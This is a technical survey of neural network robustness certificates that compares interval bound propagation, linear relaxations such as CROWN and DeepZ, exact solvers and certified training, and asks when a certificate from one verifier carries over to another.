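# Whether neural network robustness certificates carry over from one verification method to another

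## What does a robustness certificate say, and how is one computed?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. For example, if a network labels a photograph "truck", a certificate might guarantee that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 of the brightness range will not change the label. Researchers want such proofs because otherwise accurate classifiers can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by tiny, deliberately chosen changes that people often cannot see. Several kinds of program compute certificates, and they differ in precision, so one program may prove a property that another can neither prove nor disprove. It is therefore not obvious what a proof from one program implies about the result of another.

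Testing cannot replace proof, because an attack can miss inputs that the network misclassifies. The usual test, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the network's gradient towards a mistake and moves the input back into the permitted range after any step that leaves it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight on which this attack fails even with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search of the same range found an image that the network classifies as a two.

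### The property

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to the result. A ReLU network uses the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually omits it. A classifier outputs one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score.

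Bollig's first example is a ReLU network with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

Most networks have no such readable purpose. Nobody can write down in formulas which pictures show a dog, and so nobody can prove that a network recognises dogs. But it is easy to write down that small changes must not alter the answer, and this is why so much verification work concerns robustness. Take an input x whose correct class is y, and a radius ε, the largest change allowed to any single input value. With f_j for the score of class j, the network is robust at x if

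f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every class j other than y, and for every x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε in every coordinate i.

The difference on the left is the margin of the correct class over class j. The permitted inputs x′ fill a box centred at x with sides of length 2ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. Common radii ε are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

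A certificate covers every input in the box, and the box holds infinitely many. For an MNIST image of 784 pixels, the box has 2^784 corners alone. The certificate applies only to one image at one radius, with each pixel free to change independently of the others. It implies nothing about a rotated picture or a picture with a different background.

### Sound, complete, and certified accuracy

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property. Most verifiers compute a lower bound on each margin over the whole box. If all the bounds are positive, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may be too loose to show that the true margins are positive, or there may be a real counterexample.

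A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. For programs that enclose the network's possible outputs in some larger set, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the condition exactly: the computed set must contain every output that the network can produce from the box. It may contain more, but leaving out even one real output could hide a mistake. (The usual proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, which computers only approximate.)

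A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case by a proof or a counterexample. In practice, time is limited. Each instance in the yearly competition for verification tools consists of a network, a property and a timeout, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, returns "unknown" if it runs out of time before it can return "verified" or "falsified". According to *E-Globe* (2026), the verifier of that name is incomplete but still decides nearly all instances in practice.

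Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that a named verifier proves robust. Verified error is 100% minus this share. Both figures depend on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured its verified error at radius 2/255 in two ways. With interval propagation, which takes the least computation, the error was 55.88%. With a much slower procedure built on an exact solver and limited to ten minutes per image, it was 49.98%. The weights were the same both times, but the slower procedure found proofs that interval propagation had missed for about six images in a hundred.

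The dependence can be much stronger. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained an MNIST network on PGD attacks. At radius 0.1, it withstood a strong battery of attacks on 98.97% of test images, but its certified accuracy is listed as approximately zero. According to a footnote, this is because the verifier, a branch-and-bound program called MN-BaB, certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The true share of robust images lies between the certified and attack figures, which span almost the whole scale, so the zero is not evidence that the network is fragile.

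### Interval propagation

Interval propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and its half-width r. At the input, μ is the image x and every entry of r equals ε. A layer with weights W and biases b then gives

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The rule for the half-width follows from asking how far a weighted sum can move. If the j-th input value can shift by r_j in either direction, it can shift the sum by its weight times r_j, and in the worst case all these shifts point the same way, so their absolute sizes add up. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′.

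The program then applies ReLU to both ends of the interval, so [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. These are the smallest and largest outputs on the interval because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. The program converts the result back to a centre and a half-width and goes on to the next layer. The method is sound because each step's bounds contain every value that step can produce, so the final bounds contain every output the network can produce from the allowed inputs.

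The verifier certifies the image if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every rival's score. A slightly better check bounds the margin between the correct class and each rival directly, instead of bounding the two scores separately. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, so the verifier can subtract the rival's row of weights from the correct class's row before computing the bound. Anything the two scores have in common then cancels instead of widening both intervals. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

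Mao and colleagues give the small example y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each input has centre 0 and half-width 1. Their sum has centre 0 + 0 = 0 and half-width 1 + 1 = 2, so its interval is [−2, 2]. ReLU turns this into [0, 2], with centre 1 and half-width 1. Multiplying by −1 and adding 2 gives centre −1 + 2 = 1 and half-width 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. These limits happen to be exact, because y is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 2 when both are −1. If y were a margin, certification would correctly fail, because the two classes tie at the corner of the box where both inputs are 1.

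Intervals are often much looser than this, because they give the range of each neuron's value but not how those values depend on one another. The textbook gives the example of a network that adds x to −x. The output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the intervals for the two terms are [0, 1] and [−1, 0], which add up to [−1, 1]. The same thing happens in Bollig's maximum network. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the intervals for ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2) are both [0, 1], while ReLU(−x2) is always 0, so the computed output range is [0, 2]. The true output never exceeds 1. To reach 2, x2 would have to be 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second.

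### Linear relaxations and exact solvers

A linear relaxation keeps part of the information that intervals discard. It bounds each neuron between two straight lines and carries these through the network, so the final bound is a formula in the inputs, where shared terms can cancel. Only unstable neurons, those whose input can be negative or positive within the box, need an approximation; the others are already linear. The maximum network has one unstable neuron, ReLU(z) with z = x1 − x2 between −1 and 1, and the line (z + 1)/2 lies above it on that range. The output is therefore at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which never exceeds 1.5. This is tighter than the interval bound of 2 but looser than the true maximum of 1. Methods differ mainly in the lower line, which CROWN picks by a rule of thumb. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li,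 Zhong and colleagues, 2026), one pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. But the lines depend on limits for every neuron's input, and running a separate pass for each neuron gives the tightest limits.

Exact solvers also keep track of whether each unstable neuron is on or off. In the maximum network, the output is x1 if x1 is at least x2, and x2 otherwise. The output cannot exceed 1 in either case, and this bound is exact. SMT solvers, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound all search through such cases, in different ways. However, n unstable neurons can produce up to 2^n cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied an SMT solver to prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLU neurons each. Checking every combination would have been infeasible, and the solver succeeded because it could handle many neurons without splitting them into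 on and off cases.

No known algorithm avoids the explosion in every case, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some permitted input leads to an output of a specified kind, such as a wrong label. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and closed gaps in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) contains a proof that the problem is also NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, provided that they may be deep.

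A certificate answers the opposite question, whether the network behaves correctly on every permitted input. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, places this question in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence that can be checked quickly. If a network is not robust, that evidence can be a list of which neurons are on and which are off, from which a linear program can recover an offending input. Nobody knows of comparably short evidence that works for every robust network. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare verdict of "robust" can't be checked that way.

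### Training a network for certification

Ordinary training leaves a network on which bounds that are quick to compute are too loose to prove anything useful. Certified training changes the network instead of the verifier. Ideally it would minimise the worst-case loss, meaning the largest loss any input in the box can cause, but computing this is as hard as exact verification, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Adversarial training minimises the loss found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the worst case. The first certified training methods minimised an upper bound computed by a verifier.

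In the interval version of Gowal and colleagues, the program builds a pessimistic set of scores ẑ, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. The training loss is

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

where z holds the ordinary scores, y is the correct class, and ℓ is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the correct class too little probability. The first term rewards accuracy on unchanged images, the second rewards interval bounds that prove robustness. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ, typically to 1/2, and raises ε to its target; without the gradual increase in ε, results get worse. On a small MNIST network a pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, against 1.5 for ordinary training and two minutes for a competing method with a tighter relaxation. The interval bounds start out very loose and tighten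 as training proceeds, because the weights adapt to them.

The adaptation costs accuracy. Newer methods soften the cost by mixing attacks with interval bounds; one of them, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the loss at the interval bounds. Mao and colleagues measured the following on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, with MN-BaB as the verifier for all three networks:

| Training method | Correct on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Correct under attack |
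|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| Interval propagation (IBP) | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| Attacks and intervals mixed (MTL-IBP) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

For the interval-trained network, the share of images certified and the share that survive attack differ by only about 0.1 percentage points, so its robustness at this radius is known almost exactly. The mixed method does better on every measure, but about 3% of images are neither certified nor successfully attacked.

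Training a network on one verifier's bounds can leave it amenable to verification by that procedure only, and Gowal and colleagues point to several earlier studies in which this happened. They therefore compared training methods with an exact solver wherever this was computationally feasible, instead of relying on the interval bounds used to train their own networks.

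## What can pass from one verifier to another in principle?

If a sound verifier certifies an image, the certified property is true whichever verifier is run on the network next. A different verifier may still be unable to prove it, because the ability to prove a property carries over only between certain pairs of methods. Even between those methods, the ranking of several networks by certified accuracy can reverse.

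### Truth and provability

A certificate from a sound verifier proves that the margins are positive everywhere in the box. This is true of the function the network computes, whichever verifier proved it, so a complete verifier must also prove it, given enough time.

An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" instead, and tools such as α,β-CROWN then fall back on branch and bound, as *(DNN)^2* (2026) explains. If both verifiers are sound and receive the same problem, the possible pairs of verdicts mean the following:

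| Verifier A | Verifier B | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | Certified | The property holds. |
| Certified | Unknown | The property holds. B's bounds were too loose, or B ran out of time. |
| Certified | Counterexample | This cannot happen. One tool is wrong, or the two checked different problems. |
| Unknown | Unknown | Nothing. |
| Unknown | Counterexample | The property fails, and A was right not to certify it. |
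| Counterexample | Counterexample | The property fails, even if the two offending inputs differ. |

Two verifiers conflict only when one certifies an image and the other finds a counterexample, and this can happen without a faulty proof. Many networks first rescale each pixel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a radius of 2/255 on the rescaled values allows only a quarter of the change that the same radius allows on the original pixels. A verifier that applies the radius to the rescaled values may therefore correctly certify an image for which a verifier that applies it to the original pixels correctly finds a counterexample. Rounding and errors in converting the network between file formats can also cause conflicts. The quickest check is to confirm that the counterexample lies within the intended radius and to run the original network on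 it.

Definitions sometimes fail to separate being robust from being proved robust. Mao and colleagues call a classifier certifiably robust if it is robust and some sound verifier certifies it. Taken literally, this is no stronger than being robust, because a complete verifier with unlimited time would certify every robust case. Their benchmark figures, however, give only the share of images that MN-BaB certified within its time limit.

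Provability also depends on how a network computes its function. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives two ReLU networks that compute the same function, which equals 1 up to x = 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. For inputs between 0 and 1, interval propagation gives the output range [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range [0, 1] for the other. Neither network's output ever exceeds 1, but interval propagation can prove this only for the second.

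### Dominance

Verifier A dominates verifier B if A certifies everything that B certifies, on every network. Certificates from B then carry over to A, and if A cannot certify an image, B cannot either. Without dominance, one method's failure to certify an image implies nothing about whether another method can certify it. A complete verifier with unlimited time dominates every sound verifier, but it may not under a time limit.

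For verifiers that compute bounds, proving that A's bounds are never looser than B's is enough to show that B's certificates carry over to A. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues point out in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) that such proofs exist for only a few pairs of relaxations. For most other pairs, researchers rely on experiments that show which method usually certifies more.

Transfer has been proved for one pair of methods, interval propagation and its refinement hBox. The hBox method uses intervals only for unstable neurons and keeps exact linear equations for the rest, so that shared terms can cancel. Jovanović and colleagues show the difference with a small network. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons each compute ReLU(x + w), and the output is the first neuron minus the second, which is always 0. With w = 1.5, both neurons range from 0.5 to 2.5. Interval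 propagation gives an output range of [−2, 2], whereas hBox cancels the shared terms and gives exactly 0. With w = 0.5, the neurons are unstable and range from 0 to 1.5, and both methods give [−1.5, 1.5].

The proof that hBox dominates interval propagation goes through the network layer by layer and shows that hBox's interval for each neuron lies inside the ordinary one:

- At the input, the intervals are equal.
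- For a weighted sum, interval propagation adds up the extreme values of the separate terms. The hBox method finds the extremes of the whole sum, which can never lie further out.
- For a ReLU that is always off, both methods give 0. For an unstable one, both use the range from 0 to the neuron's upper limit, and hBox's upper limit is no higher. For a ReLU that is always on, hBox keeps the equation as well as the interval.
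- A neuron may be unstable by the ordinary limits and stable by hBox's tighter ones, but this can only shrink hBox's interval.

The final bounds on the margins are therefore never looser, which is all that dominance requires. Jovanović and colleagues call hBox "strictly tighter", although the bounds are equal when w = 0.5.

A proof of dominance applies only to the set-up that it assumes. The Triangle relaxation confines an unstable ReLU to the smallest triangle that contains its graph. With l and u for the lower and upper limits of the neuron's input z, its output y must satisfy

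y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Triangle is provably at least as tight as β-CROWN, a later relative of CROWN, if both use the same bounds for neurons in intermediate layers. Jovanović and colleagues note that in practice β-CROWN can certify more on ordinarily trained networks, because it also optimises those bounds while Triangle takes them as given.

### The best certified accuracy that any weights can reach

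Dominance compares two verifiers on the same weights. Jovanović and colleagues use it to compare the best weights that exist for each. Let CR(θ, ε, r) be the share of a fixed set of images for which relaxation r proves that the network with weights θ is robust at radius ε. Their Theorem 1 concerns a fixed architecture, any ε ≥ 0, and two relaxations of which r1 dominates r2. Then

max over θ of CR(θ, ε, r1) ≥ max over θ of CR(θ, ε, r2).

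To prove this, let θ2 be weights that maximize CR(θ, ε, r2). Such weights exist because the share of certified images in a finite set can take only finitely many values. With these weights, r1 certifies every image that r2 certifies, so CR(θ2, ε, r1) ≥ CR(θ2, ε, r2). The maximum for r1 over all weights is at least CR(θ2, ε, r1), so it is at least the maximum for r2.

The theorem assumes a perfect optimiser because it compares the best possible weights, which training may not find. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Jovanović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on interval bounds, and interval propagation certified 86.8% of test images. When they trained and certified the same architecture with hBox, it certified only 83.7%. This is consistent with the theorem, because hBox also certifies 86.8% for the interval-trained network, so better weights for hBox existed and training on its own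 bounds missed them. The gap was larger for a fully connected network, where hBox certified 74.0% with the interval-trained weights but only 57.0% with weights trained on its own bounds. Jovanović and colleagues attribute such gaps to jumps in the hBox bounds that mislead gradient descent. In the small network above, for example, the lower bound jumps from nearly −2 to 0 as w reaches 1.

### Rankings

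A verifier that dominates another certifies every image the other does, but it can still rank two networks differently. Suppose interval propagation certifies 60% of images for network A and 50% for network B. hBox might keep all of those certificates and add none for A but another 20% of images for B, which would put B ahead, 70% to 60%.

Reversals also occur between methods in actual use. Jovanović and colleagues compared two convolutional MNIST networks at radius 0.1, one trained on interval bounds and one on DeepZ bounds. Interval propagation certified 94.6% of images for the interval-trained network and 12% for the other. CROWN and DeepZ both certified more images for the DeepZ-trained network, about 95% compared with 92% to 93% for the interval-trained one. Neither CROWN nor DeepZ dominates interval propagation, since both certified fewer images than it did on the interval-trained network.

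The true share of robust images lies between the certified and attack figures, so one network is certain to be more robust than another only if its certified accuracy is above the other's accuracy under attack. The DeepZ-trained network barely meets this condition. The more successful of the two linear relaxations certified it on 95.1% of images, while the interval-trained network withstood PGD attacks on 95.0%. Interval propagation therefore ranked the two in the wrong order, by a gap of more than 80 percentage points. Papers on certified training risk the same error when they quote rivals' published figures, which, as Mao and colleagues observe, often come from a different verifier and time limit.

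### Theorems about intervals

Several theorems establish whether there are networks on which a given relaxation gives good bounds. These results extend to other methods when one method dominates another, meaning that its bounds are never looser. If a method gives good bounds on some network, any method that dominates it does at least as well on that network. If a method fails on every network, the methods it dominates must fail too, but others may still succeed.

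Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved the main positive result for intervals. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network on which interval propagation gives limits within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f for every box in the set. The construction cuts f horizontally into thin slices and builds a subnetwork for each one. Each subnetwork clips its output to the height of its slice, so its interval can be wrong by at most that height. At most four slices contribute an error for any box.

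Consider a two-class network whose output is positive for one class and negative for the other. If it is robust on a finite set of images, its output stays at least some distance m > 0 from zero over all their boxes. When δ is smaller than m, the theorem guarantees that there is another network that assigns the same classes to these images, and interval propagation certifies its robustness on all of them. The loose bounds of ordinary networks thus come from their weights, and other weights, perhaps in a much larger network, would avoid them. But the theorem gives no practical way to find these weights. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extended the result to other activation functions and showed that no efficient general construction exists, whatever method computes the bounds.

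The theorem carries over to every sound relaxation whose bounds are never looser than intervals. On the same network n, the new bounds lie inside the interval bounds. They also contain every actual output of n, which is within δ of f, so they cannot be too narrow. Baader, Mirman and Vechev also apply their result to CROWN and DeepPoly, but this step requires bounds that are never looser than intervals, which the MNIST figures rule out for CROWN with its usual heuristic. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, extend the theorem to Triangle and to a version of DeepPoly that always uses zero as the lower line.

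*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves an impossibility theorem that seems at first to contradict the positive result. The theorem concerns three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. The boxes around neighbouring points do not overlap when the radius is below 1, but there is no feed-forward ReLU network for which interval propagation proves all three points robust at every radius below 1.

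The proof assumes that such a network exists. Its output is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it is 0 at −1, and likewise at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, the interval bounds for some box strictly between them include that output. The bounds for some box inside (−1, 1) therefore include 0, and certification fails at any radius below 1 that is large enough to cover this box.

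A network that is robust at all these radii does exist, and it is very small:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|

For inputs between −ε and ε, intervals allow both ReLUs to equal ε at once, so the lower bound is 1 − 2ε, which proves robustness at 0 only for ε below 1/2. A linear relaxation bounds the two ReLUs from above by (x + ε)/2 and (−x + ε)/2. Their sum is ε, so the lower bound is 1 − ε, which is positive for every ε below 1. Around −2 and 2 no neuron is unstable, so the linear bounds are exact. CROWN, DeepZ and Triangle therefore all succeed on a task that is impossible for intervals, so the impossibility does not carry over to tighter methods.

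This result is also consistent with the positive theorem. At any fixed radius ε below 1, the function 1 − |x| stays at least 1 − ε away from zero on the three boxes, so applying the positive theorem with a smaller δ gives a network that intervals can certify at that radius. No single network can work for all radii up to 1, and the required precision grows without limit as the radius approaches 1. Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but benchmarks test a fixed radius, so the theorem cannot explain the gap by itself.

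Their other limit does apply at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart with alternating classes. For any radius α between 0 and 1, interval propagation cannot certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points for any such network, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At radius 0.5, it cannot certify nine or more.

The three-point theorem also depends on real-number arithmetic, since its proof uses continuity. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives a different result for floating-point arithmetic, which has only finitely many numbers. If an ideal robust classifier exists in this arithmetic, so does a network that makes exactly the same predictions and that interval analysis proves robust.

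### Limits of tighter relaxations

Baader, Müller and colleagues asked which functions each relaxation can handle without any loss. They call an analysis precise for a network if the computed output range equals the true one on every input box. For piecewise linear functions of a single input, they obtained or collected these results:

| Relaxation | Every monotone function | Every convex function | Every piecewise linear function |
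|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower line | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means each function in the class has at least one ReLU network that the method analyzes precisely. A multi-neuron relaxation bounds several neurons of a layer jointly, and one hidden layer is enough for a precise analysis of functions of one input. Tighter methods are also precise for more of the networks that represent the same function. A convex function with k kinks can be written as a straight line plus k ReLUs in 2^k ways, because each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its kink. The Triangle relaxation is precise for all of them. If the lower bound on each ReLU is always zero, the analysis is precise for only one arrangement of the ReLUs.

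With two inputs, however, Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computing max(x1, x2) can be analysed precisely by Triangle. Near a suitable point where x1 = x2, every neuron of such a network either keeps its state or switches exactly on the line x1 = x2. On that small region, the network is no easier to analyse than x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), for which linear bounds gave a maximum of 1.5 instead of 1 on the unit square. Every method that Triangle dominates also fails to be precise. The exact range of max over a box is nevertheless trivial to compute from two corners, because the function is monotone.

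The words "on every input box" are essential here. On the unit square alone, even intervals give the exact range if the network clips its own output:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)))

The inner part has the interval [0, 2], the outer ReLU turns 1 − [0, 2] = [−1, 1] into [0, 1], and the final result is also [0, 1]. The theorem rules out a single network that is exact on all boxes. Approximation is still possible, since the positive theorem for intervals shows that for any δ > 0, some network comes within δ of the exact result on every box.

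Triangle is the most precise single-neuron relaxation only among methods that treat a neuron's input as one number. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) placed the existing linear-programming relaxations in a common framework and used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds it allows. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, these bounds barely narrowed the gap between what relaxations can prove and what PGD attacks fail to break. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation that considers all of a neuron's inputs jointly. Its fast version proved more than the strongest possible method within the earlier framework.

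*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows why joint treatment helps, using the maximum of two inputs, written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). It analyses this network with a relaxation that may relate the ReLU's output to x2 as well as to x1 − x2. On the unit square, this relaxation includes the constraint ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding x2 to both sides gives an upper bound of 1 on the output, which is the exact maximum. An earlier multi-neuron method, k-ReLU, groups only unstable neurons. This network has just one, so k-ReLU gives the same upper bound as Triangle, 1.5.

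Even treating all the neurons in a layer jointly is not enough for some networks. Mao, Zhang and Vechev consider the most precise relaxation that handles one layer at a time. It passes the convex hull of the possible values (the smallest convex set that contains them) from each layer to the next. They prove that for every input region that is a convex polytope with more than one point, such as a box, and every T > 0, there is a ReLU network for which this relaxation's lower bound is at least T below the true minimum.

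A version of their construction with one input x between −1 and 1 shows the cause. Let u1 = ReLU(x + 1) and u2 = ReLU(x), and let the output be

f = 2|u1 − 1| + 2|u2 − 1/2|

where two ReLUs compute each absolute value. As x grows, the point (u1, u2) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and moves to (2, 1). The smallest value of f along this path is 1. But the convex hull of the path also contains (1, 1/2), the midpoint between its two ends, where f is 0. A layerwise relaxation cannot exclude this point, so its lower bound is at most 0. If f were a margin, the network would be robust with room to spare, and no layerwise convex relaxation could certify it.

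Mao, Zhang and Vechev also prove that the relative error can be arbitrarily large. This matters more than an arbitrarily large absolute error, which can be produced by increasing the output weights, because that enlarges the function too. Treating many layers together does not solve the problem. For any fixed share of the layers below 100%, there is a network on which a relaxation that spans that share has an error of at least T. They build this network by inserting layers that copy their input between its two halves, until no group of layers that the relaxation treats jointly reaches from one half to the other. Every method restricted to such a share therefore misses some properties that a complete verifier can prove. A relaxation that spans the whole network is exact, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.

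Mao, Zhang and Vechev also prove that for every ReLU network and every input polytope, there is an equivalent network on which the best layerwise relaxation gives exact bounds. They contrast this with the impossibility result for Triangle, but the conditions differ because their equivalent network may depend on the input region. Intervals are also exact under this condition, as the clipped maximum network shows. The construction clips the output at its true minimum and maximum, which must be known in advance, so it doesn't help with verification. Their analysis of the maximum function is better evidence of an advantage, because in that case one fixed network gives exact bounds on every box.

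Splitting the input removes the obstacle. If a verifier treats x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately in the example above, each part of the path is a straight segment and equals its own convex hull. The best layerwise relaxation then finds the true minimum of 1, even though some later ReLUs remain unstable. Mao, Zhang and Vechev compare branch and bound using this relaxation with branch and bound using a single-neuron relaxation, where the aim is exact bounds and the single-neuron version stops only when every neuron is stable. They prove that the layerwise version never needs more cases in the worst order of splitting. In one of their examples it needs exponentially fewer. The theorem does not bound running time, and each case can take much longer because the best layerwise relaxation itself takes a lot of computation for large networks.

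## Do networks trained with interval bounds stay certified under linear relaxations?

Networks trained with interval bounds keep most of their certificates under linear relaxations at small radii, but at large radii CROWN and DeepZ can miss nearly every certificate that interval propagation finds. Neither relaxation dominates interval propagation, so theory alone doesn't determine how many certificates are lost. The evidence comes from cross-tests, in which researchers train a network on one verifier's bounds and certify it with another. The main cross-tests, from 2018 to 2022, use small image classifiers, and a 2026 experiment makes a similar comparison on text.

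### The usual order of the methods

Linear relaxations usually certify far more images than interval propagation on networks trained without any verifier. Jovanović and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST in the ordinary way and tried to certify the test images at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07. Averaged over this range, CROWN certified about 48% of images, DeepZ 43%, hBox 25% and interval propagation 10%. They also trained the same architecture on PGD attacks at radius 0.3 and tested it at radii up to 0.4. The averages were 57% for CROWN, 52% for DeepZ and 5% for interval propagation.

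The order was the same on all eight networks tested, which covered three image datasets and both convolutional and fully connected designs. This is what researchers usually mean when they call CROWN "tighter" than interval propagation. These results alone would suggest that CROWN can also certify more inputs on an interval-trained network.

### After interval training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, found that networks trained with interval bounds can lose most of their certified accuracy under linear relaxations. They trained four-layer convolutional networks on interval bounds and certified them with interval propagation, CROWN and CAP, which is equivalent to DeepZ. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the verified error was 10.68% with interval propagation, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with CAP. The table gives all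 their results as certified accuracy.

| Images and radius | IBP | CROWN | DeepZ (CAP) | Share of interval certificates CROWN can reproduce, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.17% | 92.95% | 91.10% | 99% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 92.63% | 75.83% | 54.63% | 82% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.32% | 34.74% | 2.23% | 39% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 83.24% | 0.43% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 76.51% | 63.15% | 55.36% | 83% |
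| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 41.25% | 39.17% | 37.06% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.66% | 17.32% | 8.56% | 65% |

Interval propagation certified the most images in every row, and CROWN always certified more than DeepZ.

The last column is an upper limit because the published totals do not show which images each method certified. At radius 0.3 on MNIST, CROWN certified 34.74% of images and interval propagation certified 89.32%. If interval propagation certified every image that CROWN did, CROWN reproduced 34.74/89.32, or 39%, of the interval certificates. If it missed some of them, CROWN reproduced fewer. Any images that only CROWN certified would also be a reason to run both methods, since a proof from either one is enough.

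### The train-by-certify grid

Jovanović and colleagues ran a broader cross-test, training networks with each of several relaxations and certifying each network with all of them. In the results table of the paper's 2022 version, the column headings for CROWN and DeepZ appear to be swapped. The table lists the CROWN-trained network's score of 70.2% at radius 0.3 under the DeepZ heading, but the paper's main results give 70.2% for training and certifying with CROWN. The text also describes CROWN as often slightly better than DeepZ on DeepZ-trained networks, which fits the numbers only if the headings are swapped.

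The 2019 results point the same way. Under the printed headings, DeepZ would certify 46.7% of images for the interval-trained network at radius 0.3 and CROWN only 12.4%, although Zhang and colleagues found CROWN ahead of DeepZ on every interval-trained network. With the headings exchanged, the convolutional MNIST networks give these certified accuracies:

| Radius | Trained with | Certified with the same method | Certified with another method |
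|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | IBP | 94.6% | CROWN 92.9%, DeepZ 92.3% |
| 0.1 | DeepZ | about 95% | IBP 12% |
| 0.3 | IBP | 86.8% | hBox 86.8%, CROWN 46.7%, DeepZ 12.4% |
| 0.3 | CROWN | 70.2% | IBP 0% |

hBox's bounds are always at least as tight as those from interval propagation, so it keeps every interval certificate. CROWN and DeepZ have no such guarantee, and at radius 0.3, CROWN missed at least 46% of the interval certificates and DeepZ missed at least 86%.

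These losses are much larger than the variation in the interval score between training runs. Jovanović and colleagues repeated the interval training with ten random seeds, and interval propagation certified between 85.0% and 86.8% of images. The network in the table is the best of the ten. The CROWN score may vary more from run to run, because interval training does nothing to control it.

### How the loss varies with radius, data and architecture

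The radius has the clearest effect. In the 2019 test on MNIST, CROWN trailed interval propagation by about 1 percentage point at radius 0.1, 17 points at 0.2, 55 at 0.3 and 83 at 0.4. DeepZ fell behind sooner, trailing by 38 points at 0.2. On CIFAR-10, CROWN's gap also grew, from 2 points at radius 2/255 to 9 points at 8/255. CROWN and DeepZ lose certificates because their linear lower bounds for unstable neurons can fall below zero, although a ReLU's output never does.

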